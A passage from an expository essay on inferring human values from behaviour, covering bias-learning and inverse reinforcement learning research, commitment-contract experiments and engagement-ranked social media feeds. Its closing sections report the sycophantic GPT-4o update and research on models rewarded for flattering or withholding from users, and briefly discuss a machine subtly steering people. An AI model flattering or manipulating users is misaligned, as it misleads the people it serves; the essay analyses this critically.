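Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could carry out this programme in practice. They add that one version, which treats biases as good solutions to the problems of our ancestors' environments, would work only if human goals were roughly the same as evolution's, and they aren't.

### Learning biases from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner, meaning how a person turns rewards into actions, from data. They trained a neural network to imitate it, then used the network to infer rewards from actions. Because the theorem rules out doing this with no assumptions, they made two assumptions.

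They first assumed that a person plans the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough, because someone who always pursues her goals behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goals and always works against them. So they added a second assumption, which differed between their two methods. In one, they assumed that the learner knew what the person wanted in some tasks and could learn her biases there. In the other, they assumed that she was close to optimal, so they started with a network trained on perfect planners and then adjusted it to fit her.

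The tests used twelve kinds of simulated people, with and without noise, moving around small grids. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly with the rewards it had inferred and measuring the share of the available true reward this earned. A network that assumed people were optimal averaged 67 per cent, and one that assumed they followed the Boltzmann rule averaged 80 per cent. Methods that were given the rewards in some tasks averaged almost 90 per cent, and those that started by assuming people were near-optimal averaged 85 or 86 per cent, depending on the training procedure.

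Without the near-optimal start, the score fell to about zero. But one of the versions that failed this way was the best at predicting behaviour. For simulated people who planned perfectly, it got 72 per cent of their actions right on new grids, compared with about 62 per cent for the method that knew some of the rewards. It may have found something like the habit explanation of Mara, in which the planner alone accounts for the behaviour.

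Learning the planner also introduced error, because a neural network only approximates good planning. On perfect planners, an exact model of perfect planning scored 98 per cent, while the two learned methods scored 86 or 87. The exact model also beat the learned methods on naive discounters without noise, at 96 per cent against 91 or less, even though it wrongly treated them as optimal. When the naive discounters were also noisy, its score fell to 48 per cent, while the method that was given some of the rewards scored 98.5.

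Assuming that Mara's choices are near-optimal would settle the question we wanted to answer, in favour of drinking. Using known rewards is more promising. We can be fairly sure that she wants to catch her morning train, so a learner could study the mistakes she makes on the way to the station. But it would have to assume that she makes the same kinds of mistake about wine, and Shah and colleagues admit that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

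### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) considers a different problem, which is how to predict what people value without having seen them act on it. Nobody has watched him run away from a scorpion in his bedroom, yet anyone can tell that he wouldn't want one there. He argues that a machine could make such predictions because people value many things as means to others. If Miriam values avoiding flu and believes that a vaccine helps, the machine can infer that she values being vaccinated without seeing her go to a clinic.

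His formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over the outcomes x that o affects

Here r(o) is the value of o for its own sake, and Impact is how much the person believes o changes the expected value of x. Suppose Miriam gives flu a value of −10 and no flu a value of 0, and believes that the vaccine cuts her risk from 20 to 5 per cent. If she doesn't value vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is (−10 × 0.05) − (−10 × 0.20) = 1.5.

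De Font-Reaulx's proposal therefore preserves some of the reasons that a bare ranking leaves out. If a learner knows that Mara values sleeping well and that she believes wine spoils her sleep, it could infer that abstaining has some value for her, which her ten evenings didn't show.

De Font-Reaulx assumes that people's values fit together rationally, given their beliefs. This doesn't solve the problem of reversals. If we multiply all of Miriam's basic values by −1, then under the formula her derived values also change sign, and the structure is as rational as before. She might want to catch flu, value staying unvaccinated, and go to the clinic against her own values. To rule this out, the learner needs at least one value that it can trust, and de Font-Reaulx does allow it to start with information about what the person values and believes.

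He also leaves open what an assistant should do when a value rests on a false belief. His example is a man who smokes only because he thinks it barely affects his health. The structure would reveal the mistake, but somebody still has to decide whether to help him get what he wants or what he would want if he knew better.

### Choice models that are slightly wrong

Every choice model simplifies people, so designers need to know how wrong a model can be before it gives misleading values. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works this out for the standard models. Suppose a learner assumes model f, but the person follows model g. The error is harmless, in the paper's strictest sense, if any reward function R₁ the learner could infer ranks every possible way of behaving in the same order as the true reward function R₂. In symbols,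 whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ must give the same order.

By this standard, a learner that assumes people are optimal must be exactly right about how they choose. A learner that uses the Boltzmann rule can be wrong only about the size of β, as long as β is positive. This agrees with the calculations for Mara, in which the sign of β determined whether drinking or abstaining came first, and its size affected only the gap between them.

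In almost any model of this sort, ordinary mistakes about what a person's actions lead to, or about how much she discounts the future, can distort what a learner infers about her values. Suppose a woman turns down a task that costs her 6 today and pays 10 tomorrow, because she gives tomorrow's rewards half weight. A learner that assumes she gives them 90 per cent of their weight will conclude that the payment is worth less than 6.7 to her.

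Small errors in the record of behaviour can matter too. Under the Boltzmann rule with β at 1, someone who slightly prefers tea picks it 51 per cent of the time, and someone who slightly prefers coffee picks tea 49 per cent of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but a few miscounted cups could make one look like the other. Skalse and Abate prove that a model is safe from such errors only if very different reward functions always produce clearly different behaviour, and none of the standard models meets that condition. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also concludes that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

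These results show that an error can mislead the learner for some reward function, not that it usually will. Chan and colleagues, whose experiments Skalse and Abate cite, found that wrong models of people can produce large errors but that better models reduce them. So improving the models is still worthwhile, even though no realistic model will be exactly right.

The computer scientists Steinhardt and Evans had earlier described how such errors might arise in practice. A man walks to a café that has already closed. If the learner assumes he knew the opening hours, it infers that he wanted a walk. A woman keeps forgetting her passwords, and a learner with no model of forgetting may infer that she likes resetting them.

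In another simulation, a woman has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. After six days of delay, a learner that assumed she chose optimally apart from random noise gave a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did it, the learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to its starting value. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability to her not caring.

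Steinhardt and Evans's most worrying example is someone who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which he simply enjoys boring work predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but if it has a few details wrong and misses two days, it scores worse. A designer who picks the model that predicts better will then pick the one that has his values wrong. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions that bear most on the person's goals, such as the one for day 100, but the designer would need some idea of his goals to know which predictions those are.

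### Looking inside the person

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate one way out with a game of poker. A player has a full house, and her opponent can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want his money and be relying on the odds. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence to mean that he has the tens. Calling is sensible in either case, even though the two goals are opposites.

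If the player were a computer program, we could read the code to see whether it estimated the chance of winning from the cards or from the opponent's manner. Two programs can make the same call in different ways, so the code contains information that the call doesn't. But we would also have to know that a variable named "chance of winning" represents that chance, and this is much harder to establish in a brain.

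Armstrong later built a research agenda on this idea. He proposes to look for preferences in people's internal judgements, where the theorem about behaviour doesn't apply. His basic unit is a *partial preference*, in which a person mentally compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as waking up with or without a hangover. Each partial preference is weighted by how strongly she feels it. To learn about comparisons she hasn't made yet, a machine would rely on her answers to short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change her mind.

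Armstrong then combines these judgements into a single utility function. Some are preferences about the world, and others are about Mara's identity, such as her wish to be someone who keeps her resolutions. He treats the identity preferences separately because they seem more fragile. Preferences about preferences, which he calls meta-preferences, raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern. Suppose Mara's craving has a weight of 5 and her concern for her health a weight of 3. If her wish not to be ruled by the craving halves its weight to 2.5, the total favours abstaining.

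This resembles Frankfurt's second-order volitions, but Armstrong doesn't automatically give the higher level priority. A weak meta-preference need not override strong love for a particular person or empathy for an enemy. Huckleberry Finn's sympathy for Jim could therefore survive his disapproval of it, depending on the weight each is given and the rules for combining them. Armstrong regards the result as something people construct, and says that treating mental comparisons as a person's preferences is itself a normative assumption.

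*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the aim but objects that the plan has too many hand-designed parts. In image recognition, researchers spent years designing features by hand, and then much larger models with hardly any of them did better. The critic also suspects that most of the difficulty is hidden in the first step. To extract a partial preference, a machine must recognise which picture of the world the person has in mind, which already requires much of the skill in understanding people that the plan was supposed to provide. The critic further objects that people are unreliable about the higher levels, and often endorse principles for resolving their own conflicts that would be disastrous if a machine followed them.

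One reader replied that better learning algorithms might be enough. A machine could find every reasonable way of extending a person's judgements to new cases, then ask her about the cases where these disagree. The critic answered that examples alone never determine how to generalise from them, so the designer has to supply that information through the choice of model and training method. Questions could still rule out many possibilities in familiar situations, but they would help less in strange ones, where people's answers tend to contradict each other.

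Armstrong also points out that people tend to reject values others hand them, so if a machine told Mara what she really preferred, she would probably say it was wrong. He suggests involving people in constructing the account of their values, so that they are more willing to accept the result. He even wonders whether the machine should subtly steer them towards the result if it were known to be safe. But if the machine steered Mara, her agreement would no longer be good evidence that it had understood her.

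## Smokers and phone users who bind themselves in advance

Defenders of the preference account have a good reply to much of this. They can say that Mara's resolution does show in her behaviour, but we have been watching the wrong behaviour. Suppose that on Sunday she tells her supermarket to refuse any wine order from her until Friday. She has then chosen which options she will have on Tuesday, and that choice reveals something about her that we couldn't see from her seven evenings of drinking.

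Arrangements like this, which penalise a later lapse or make it impossible, are called commitment contracts. Economists say that people who want them have a "preference for commitment", meaning only that these people would rather have fewer options. This differs from a commitment in the sense used so far, which is a stance that something is to count as a reason, although one may lead to the other.

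### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

The best-known model of such choices is in Gul and Pesendorfer's *Temptation and Self-Control* (2001). In their example, a woman chooses a menu in the morning, when she isn't hungry, and a meal from that menu at lunchtime. Under the standard theory, she judges a menu by its best dish, so if she prefers salad, adding a burger makes no difference to her. If she prefers the menu without the burger, the standard theory is wrong about her.

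Gul and Pesendorfer score a menu A like this:

U(A) = max(u + v) − max v

Here u measures how good each dish would be for her if it were the only one available, and v measures how strongly it tempts her at lunchtime. Both maxima are over the dishes on the menu, and she eats the dish with the highest u + v. Suppose the salad has u = 5 and v = 0, and the burger has u = 3 and v = 4.

| Menu | max(u + v) | max v | U | She eats |
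|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 5 | 0 | 5 | Salad |
| Burger only | 7 | 4 | 3 | Burger |
| Both | 7 | 4 | 3 | Burger |

In the morning, she ranks the salad-only menu above the full menu, by 5 to 3, but at lunch she eats the burger whenever she can. A learner given only her lunch choices would infer that she prefers burgers.

If the burger's v drops to 1, the salad totals 5 at lunch and the burger 4, so she eats the salad, but the full menu scores only 4 because resisting the burger subtracts 1. She eats the same lunches as a woman whom burgers don't tempt, but unlike that woman, she would walk a little further to a vegetarian restaurant.

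Gul and Pesendorfer prove that some u and v represent a person's ranking of menus exactly when the ranking meets four conditions. Three adapt the usual conditions of expected utility theory. The fourth, Set Betweenness, requires that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she likes a menu combining the two no more than A and no less than B.

That excludes some familiar kinds of temptation. Suppose she craves salt on half her days and sugar on the other half, and can't predict which. A menu of salad and crisps, or of salad and cake, tempts her on half her days. A menu with all three tempts her every day, so it can be worse than either of the smaller menus. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases but set them aside to stay close to the standard theory. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* argues that some of the excluded cases may matter in applications, and proposes two other conditions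 instead.

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to the model, because choosing a menu is behaviour too. A woman who loves burgers and perversely picks menus without them would produce the same record. To rule her out, we have to assume that people choose menus sensibly even when they choose meals badly. This is a fairly modest assumption about someone who isn't hungry yet, and much easier to accept than assuming that Mara chooses well at seven in the evening.

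But the model gives authority to whichever ranking came first. If Huckleberry Finn had posted his letter to Miss Watson, his later sympathy for Jim could not have prevented Jim's capture. Under the model, returning Jim would be what Huck wanted, and his friendship would be the temptation. The function u also leaves out reasons, so a dieter and a woman who objects to killing animals could have the same numbers.

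Gul and Pesendorfer's diner also foresees her cravings perfectly. Alice, the naive planner who ended up in the doughnut shop, would see no need to avoid the full menu. So this defence of the preference account depends on how many people foresee their lapses and act on that knowledge.

### Smokers who bet on quitting

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with a bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao to test a contract for smokers. Bank staff approached 2,000 smokers, mostly in the street, and offered the contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. A smoker who signed deposited at least 50 pesos, about $1, in an account that paid no interest. For six months he could add money but not withdraw it, and then he took a urine test for nicotine. He got his money back if he passed, but the bank gave it to charity if he failed or didn't turn up.

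Of the 781 smokers, 83 (11 per cent) signed. By the end they had staked an average of about 550 pesos, roughly the price of six months' cigarettes, and 66 per cent failed to quit.

In a surprise test a year after the offer, when no deposits depended on the result, smokers who had received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group. The range reflects different assumptions about people without a test result. Between about 9 and 15 per cent of the control group had quit.

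The signers can't account for all of this difference. In the largest wave of the experiment, 515 smokers were offered the contract. If we count everyone without a result as still smoking, 11.5 per cent of them passed, compared with 8.5 per cent of the control group, or about 15 extra quitters. Only 9 of the 49 signers in that wave passed, so even if none of those nine would have quit otherwise, about six of the extra quitters had refused the contract. Those six may be due to chance, since the difference in this wave falls just short of statistical significance. Or the offer itself may have encouraged some smokers to try to quit on their own, a possibility that Giné and colleagues raise.

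It is also unclear what the signers wanted. Most of the smokers could have a collector pick up their deposits every week, and 11.9 per cent of them signed. Among those who had to take their deposits to the bank, only 4.3 per cent signed. J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a network of researchers who study poverty, notes that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the money and how much from the visits. A smoker might sign because he wants to be bound, or because he wants someone to ask him every week how it is going.

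### Savers who lock their money away

The same bank had earlier offered a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and had the bank offer the account to 710 of them. Customers chose a date or an amount and couldn't withdraw their money until they reached it, except in an emergency. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so under the standard theory there is no reason to want it. Yet 202 of the 710 (28 per cent) opened one.

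After a year, the average savings of everyone offered the account had risen by 411 pesos (about $8) more than the control group's, or 81 per cent of their starting savings. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10 per cent level. Half the accounts never held more than the opening deposit.

Before offering the account, Ashraf and colleagues asked people to choose between hypothetical sums of money at different times. Women who were impatient about the present but patient about the future were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. The preference account depends on this link between wanting to be bound and the reversals that make binding useful. For men, the difference was under 5 points and not significant.

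A locked account also keeps money away from husbands, parents and cousins. If a woman opens one because her brother keeps asking for loans, her choice is not evidence about her self-control. Single women were, if anything, keener on the account than married women, which counts against the idea that wives were hiding money from their husbands. But single women in the region usually live with their extended families, so they may have wanted to keep money from their relatives.

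When 110 of the accounts reached their date, the owners of 109 left the money where it was. They may have been glad of the restriction, but people who never got round to visiting the bank would have done the same.

### Limits on phones

For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements. All of them installed an app that recorded their screen time. A randomly chosen group could also use it to set daily limits on other apps, and any change took effect the next day. In most cases, users who reached a limit could not immediately override it.

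Access to a feature for setting time limits reduced use of social media, web browsers and YouTube by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and still had them in place in the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

This is better evidence than a single signature, because participants could have loosened their limits on any day and most didn't. The experiment also suggests how far use can differ from what people would choose in advance. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, combines the results with a model of habits and attributes 31 per cent of use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. A learner that took screen time at face value, or a feed that ranked posts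 by engagement, would count those minutes as preferred.

Participants vary widely around the average. In the model's estimates, self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. An assistant that cut everyone's use by 48 minutes a day would deprive many people of phone use they wanted.

The experiment took place in 2020, near the start of the pandemic and before short videos became so popular. The participants were volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their stated ideals. According to the brief, most phones and large platforms now have built-in limits, but people rarely use them, partly because they are hard to find in the settings.

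The brief also describes a comparison that Allcott and colleagues are still analysing. When participants reached a limit, some could extend it at once, some had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. If temptation fades quickly, a user who has to wait even two minutes is deciding about a time when the urge will be weaker. An extension she still wants after the wait would then be better evidence that she has a use for the app.

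### People who sign contracts in both directions

A gym study provides the strongest evidence against the preference account's reply. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 people contracts that could restrict or penalise them but never earn them extra money. Many people took contracts to exercise more, and Carrera and colleagues report that they did exercise significantly more. But about half of those who took a contract to go to the gym more also took one to go less.

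Few people can have wanted both to go more and to go less. Some may have signed to please the researchers, or guessed because they couldn't work out what the contract was worth to them. If 100 people sign up to go more and 50 of them also sign up to go less, we learn little from the first signature about what those 50 want. Some of the other 50 may also have guessed, and just happened to turn down the second contract.

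Carrera and colleagues also found little connection between taking a contract and people's actual or perceived inconsistency over time. Giving participants information that made them more aware of such inconsistency reduced demand for the contracts. This counts against the view that people take contracts because they foresee their lapses. The information may have made some people realise they would probably pay the penalty.

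Allcott and colleagues think this problem affects their study much less. The gym contracts were unfamiliar and people chose them once, whereas phone users kept their limits for 12 weeks. The use of limits was also strongly correlated with other signs that people thought they had a self-control problem. I would expect this if most of them really wanted the limits. A learner can apply the same checks.

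The terms of a contract are also hard to interpret. *Nudges in Exercise Commitment Contracts* reports a trial that randomly nudged more than 4,000 people seeking exercise contracts towards a length of eight or 20 weeks. Those nudged towards 20 weeks chose longer contracts, so a learner that took length as a measure of resolve would partly be measuring the nudge.

### Savers who choose the wrong penalty

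A person can also mean what she signs and still choose badly. John, in *When Commitment Fails*, studied another savings account in the Philippines, where clients set their own instalments and their own penalty for falling behind. A summary of the same title by Innovations for Poverty Action, which ran the study, reports that 27 per cent of those offered the account took it. Average savings at the bank rose considerably, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted and lost money.

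John's explanation is that people who only partly foresee their temptations may choose penalties too small to deter them from giving in. Suppose a client expects to value skipping an instalment at 100 pesos, so she sets a penalty of 150. When the instalment is due, she values skipping it at 200, so she skips it and pays the penalty. She would have been better off without the contract. She could have set a penalty of 250 and never paid it if she had foreseen the full 200, and she wouldn't have signed if she had foreseen no temptation at all.

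So a small penalty may mean that she cares little about saving, or that she cares a great deal but misjudged what would tempt her. We can't tell which from her default, because she would have defaulted in either case.

### What a learner may infer from a signature or a refusal

Most people who fail to do what they intend have made no binding commitment to do it. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reviews how often people fail to act on their intentions and why. Prestwich (2015) gives figures from an earlier review by Sheeran of studies on exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47 per cent of people who intended to act didn't, while 7 per cent of those who intended not to act did.

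These figures imply that action is much better evidence of intention than inaction is. If 100 people intend to go for screening and 100 intend not to, the figures imply that 60 will go, of whom 53 (88 per cent) intended to. Of the 140 who stay away, 47 (34 per cent) had intended to go. A learner that took staying away as a sign of not caring would misjudge about a third of them. Many of those people probably forgot or couldn't get an appointment, so a contract designed to defeat temptation wouldn't have helped them much.

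When someone buys a contract, a learner may infer that she probably expected to lapse and, when she bought it, wanted to be stopped. It should be more confident if she turns down the opposite contract, keeps renewing the one she has, and says she wants the result it is meant to produce. Even then, it has learned only what she wanted when she signed. If Mara's sister gets engaged on Tuesday, the supermarket will still refuse to send champagne, although Mara may reasonably have changed her mind.

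Refusal tells a learner much less. Giné and colleagues had asked the smokers about their plans before making the offer:

| Before the offer | Signed (83 people) | Refused (698 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to stop at some time in their life | 85.5% | 72.3% |
| Wanted to stop now | 28.9% | 15.9% |
| Expected to quit within six months | 74.1% | 48.3% |
| Avoided places that made them want to smoke | 65.8% | 50.5% |

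Before the offer, 72.5 per cent of the whole group wanted to stop at some point, as did 72.3 per cent of those who later refused. A learner that saw a smoker refuse should therefore hardly have changed its estimate of whether that smoker wanted to stop. Even among those who wanted to stop *now*, only about 18 per cent signed.

Some of those who refused presumably had no wish to quit. Others may have been confident that they could manage alone, since nearly half of all who refused expected to quit within six months. That confidence was often misplaced. In the largest wave, at most about 18 per cent of those who refused passed the surprise test a year later, whatever is assumed about missing results. But confidence can't be the main difference between the two groups, because those who signed were even more confident. Reasons unrelated to smoking, such as poverty or distrust of the bank, could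 also have put people off.

Some people dislike being bound. Mara might think that a week without wine doesn't count as keeping her resolution if the supermarket wouldn't sell her any. She wants to be someone who can have a bottle in the kitchen and leave it there. If she turns down the block on wine orders for that reason, she is refusing because of her commitment, and a learner would be wrong to take her refusal as proof that she doesn't mind drinking.

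## Feeds and chat assistants trained on clicks and approval

Most people never sign a contract that limits their own choices. The companies that run social media feeds learn instead from behaviour that costs a user almost nothing, such as a click, a reply or another minute of scrolling. A typical engagement-based feed works roughly like this:

1. The platform gathers a pool of posts that it could show a user.
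2. A program that has learned from past behaviour estimates how likely she is to click on each post, like it, share it or reply to it.
3. The platform multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes weighted sums of this kind as common in the industry. Suppose a click counts for 1 and a reply for 10. A friend's holiday photo has a 20 per cent chance of a click and a 1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. An insult aimed at a politician has a 15 per cent chance of a click and a 3 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45 and appears first in the feed. Its score is the same whether the user would reply to cheer or to complain.

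A company can rank posts this way without believing that clicks show what people value. But if it treats longer visits as proof that a new version of the feed is better *for users*, it makes the same inference as someone who concludes from Mara's seven evenings that she prefers drinking.

### Two selves and a bowl of crisps

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that makes this inference with good intentions. They compare it to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing that a guest has emptied it. The guest may love crisps, or she may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

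In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, like Peysakhovich's dieter. Here, though, the impulsive self acts faster and can keep the user scrolling before the reflective self has a say. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the reflective self, for as long as it still wants to be there.
- W is the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing during the time it takes to read a post.
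- q is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that a post hooks the impulsive self, so that she moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

On average, the reflective self gets what it came for over 1/(1 − q) posts and gains v − W on each. The impulsive self then keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) posts, each of which costs her W. Adding the two parts of the visit together gives

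benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected benefit is negative, she doesn't visit at all. With W at 1, v at 2 and q at 0.9, the results are:

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

As posts become more moreish, each extra post she views reduces her benefit by 1. Her visits are longest, at 20 posts, when p is 10/11, and her benefit is then zero. If the platform makes its posts slightly more moreish still, she quits. The people running it would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, and they could not have predicted the collapse from the length of her visits.

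They would also struggle to tell good changes from bad ones. Suppose the platform improves its posts so that q rises from 0.9 to about 0.93 and p stays at 0. She views 14 posts, as she did when p was 0.8, but her benefit is now 14 instead of 6. A platform that measures only the length of her visit can't distinguish the two cases.

Moreishness isn't always bad for her, since posts that hook people can also be worth reading. If v rises from 2 to 2.4 as p increases from 0 to 1, her benefit rises from 10 at p = 0 to 11 at p = 0.5, then falls. But the longest visits, of about 24 posts, are still worth nothing to her.

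This is a proof that a well-meaning platform could fail its users, but it includes no data on whether any platform has. Like Peysakhovich's, the model treats the reflective self's preferences as the user's true ones. It also assumes that she correctly predicts what a visit will be worth on average. Someone who underestimates how long she will stay could keep coming back after her visits had become bad for her, and the platform could not even learn from her leaving.

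### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited Twitter's engagement-based algorithm. They compared the tweets it picked for each participant with those the participant would have seen in chronological order, and asked participants about both sets. The chronological tweets provide a baseline, since a user's feed might be angry only because they follow angry people.

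The algorithm amplified emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. Participants said these tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected. This is much closer to the bowl of crisps than to a feed that gives people what they want, but it is weaker evidence about values, because a participant's opinion of a tweet is a stated preference that she may not have thought about for long.

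Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what participants said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it risked reinforcing echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they already hold. A user could value hearing from the other side and still give a low rating to nearly every tweet from it. Her ratings of single tweets would not reflect that value, so the platform would need to ask her about the feed as a whole.

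### Young adults design a feed

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, asked people about whole feeds. They recruited Americans aged 18 to 24 and gave them one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. Participants then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same types, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but did not engage with them more.

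Twenty of them went on to an hour-long interview. Each chose one of three imaginary people, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and built a feed for that person from 15 posts. The interviewer then showed them the same posts ranked by how much engagement each had originally received.

The participants' feeds resembled the engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. More trustworthy sources appeared near the top. Eleven participants said a feed should provide accuracy or trustworthiness, while five mentioned entertainment. Most were more satisfied with their own feeds than with the engagement ranking.

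The study doesn't measure how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately kept only people who showed one. Their criterion was also easy to meet. They counted anyone who engaged with low-quality news after giving that type of content one coin or none, but with ten coins for eight posts, even a person who spread them as evenly as possible would give most posts one coin. They may also have widened the gap by telling people to react instinctively to the first set of posts but to think about an ideal feed when dividing the coins.

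Building a feed for somebody else makes it easier to be candid, but it may also bring out what people think others should read. Two of the 20 participants took the company's side and tried to keep the imaginary user on the site. Two others wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources to trust, and built feeds close to the engagement ranking. A system that inferred values only from the finished feeds would have trouble telling the two pairs apart.

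The participants' feeds contained about as wide a political mix as the engagement ranking, and Kim and colleagues offer this as a reason to worry less about echo chambers. I don't think this finding counts for much against the Twitter result, because Kim and colleagues had chosen the 15 posts to include both sides. Any feed built from most of those posts would be fairly mixed.

### Sliders for nineteen values

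Jahanbakhsh and colleagues went further and re-ranked people's own Twitter feeds by values the users had chosen. They used a list of 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model scores each tweet from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value.
2. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more).
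3. The system multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the tweets by their totals, and keeps Twitter's order for any ties.

A tweet that scores 6 for caring gets 6 points for a user who weights caring at 1 and −6 for a user who weights it at −1. The language model's scores were slightly closer to the average human judgement than a typical individual's were, with a mean error of 0.95 points compared with 1.07.

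In the first experiment, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds made from their own tweets, one in Twitter's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and said which contained more of that value. They were right 76.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. About 37 per cent got all four rounds right, compared with 6 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised caring about 90 per cent of the time, but did no better than chance at recognising avoiding upsetting other people.

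In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who changed more than one. This is a problem for anyone hoping to capture all of a person's values, since most people care about more than one thing.

Among the 47 people who could adjust all 19 sliders, the settings correlated moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). The order of their re-ranked feeds was almost unrelated to Twitter's order, with an average correlation of 0.06 (1 means identical and −1 means reversed). Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this to mean that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see. But sorting the tweets by almost anything unrelated to engagement, such as the number of vowels, would also give a correlation near zero, so the low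 correlation doesn't by itself show that Twitter's order was worse.

They also found that pleasure and novelty were the strongest values in the feeds as Twitter ranked them. Without a chronological comparison, we can't tell how much of that is due to the algorithm and how much to what people post. The experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. Nobody used such a feed for a month, so we don't know whether they would have kept using it or been glad they did.

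### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Chat assistants can go wrong in a similar way. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. OpenAI said it had added a new reward signal to the model's training based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it acknowledged can favour more agreeable answers. It said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

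A small change in weights can be enough to tip the balance. Suppose a user asks whether her business plan is sound. A frank answer scores 6 on the main signal and 3 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering one scores 4 and 7. If the thumbs-up signal has a weight of 0.25, the frank answer wins by 6.75 to 5.75. If it has a weight of 1, the flattering answer wins by 11 to 9. (These scores are invented.)

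A thumbs-up, unlike a click, is a stated preference, so OpenAI was asking people what they liked. The problem was that it asked about one answer at a time, when praise is most pleasant and before anything has gone wrong with the business. The usual checks didn't catch the problem either. OpenAI said its tests and a trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was wrong with the model's manner.

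A year earlier, Carroll, Foote and colleagues had described the general danger in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). When people judge answers after reading them, training can reward a model for winning them over by any means that works, including flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out. The GPT-4o update fits this description well. But OpenAI changed several things at once, so we can't tell how flattering the model would have been with the thumbs-up data alone.

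### Misreading users, or not minding

Such cases have at least three possible explanations. A company may have misread what its users value, it may have wanted engagement regardless of what they valued, or its system may have changed the behaviour it was learning from.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that misreading users would be enough to cause this failure, since the platform in their model aims only to benefit its users. They add that a charity's browser plug-in would fail in the same way if it relied only on engagement. The Twitter audit and the coin experiment support part of this explanation, because both found that people engage with things they don't say they want. Allcott and colleagues' experiment with phone limits also supports part of it.

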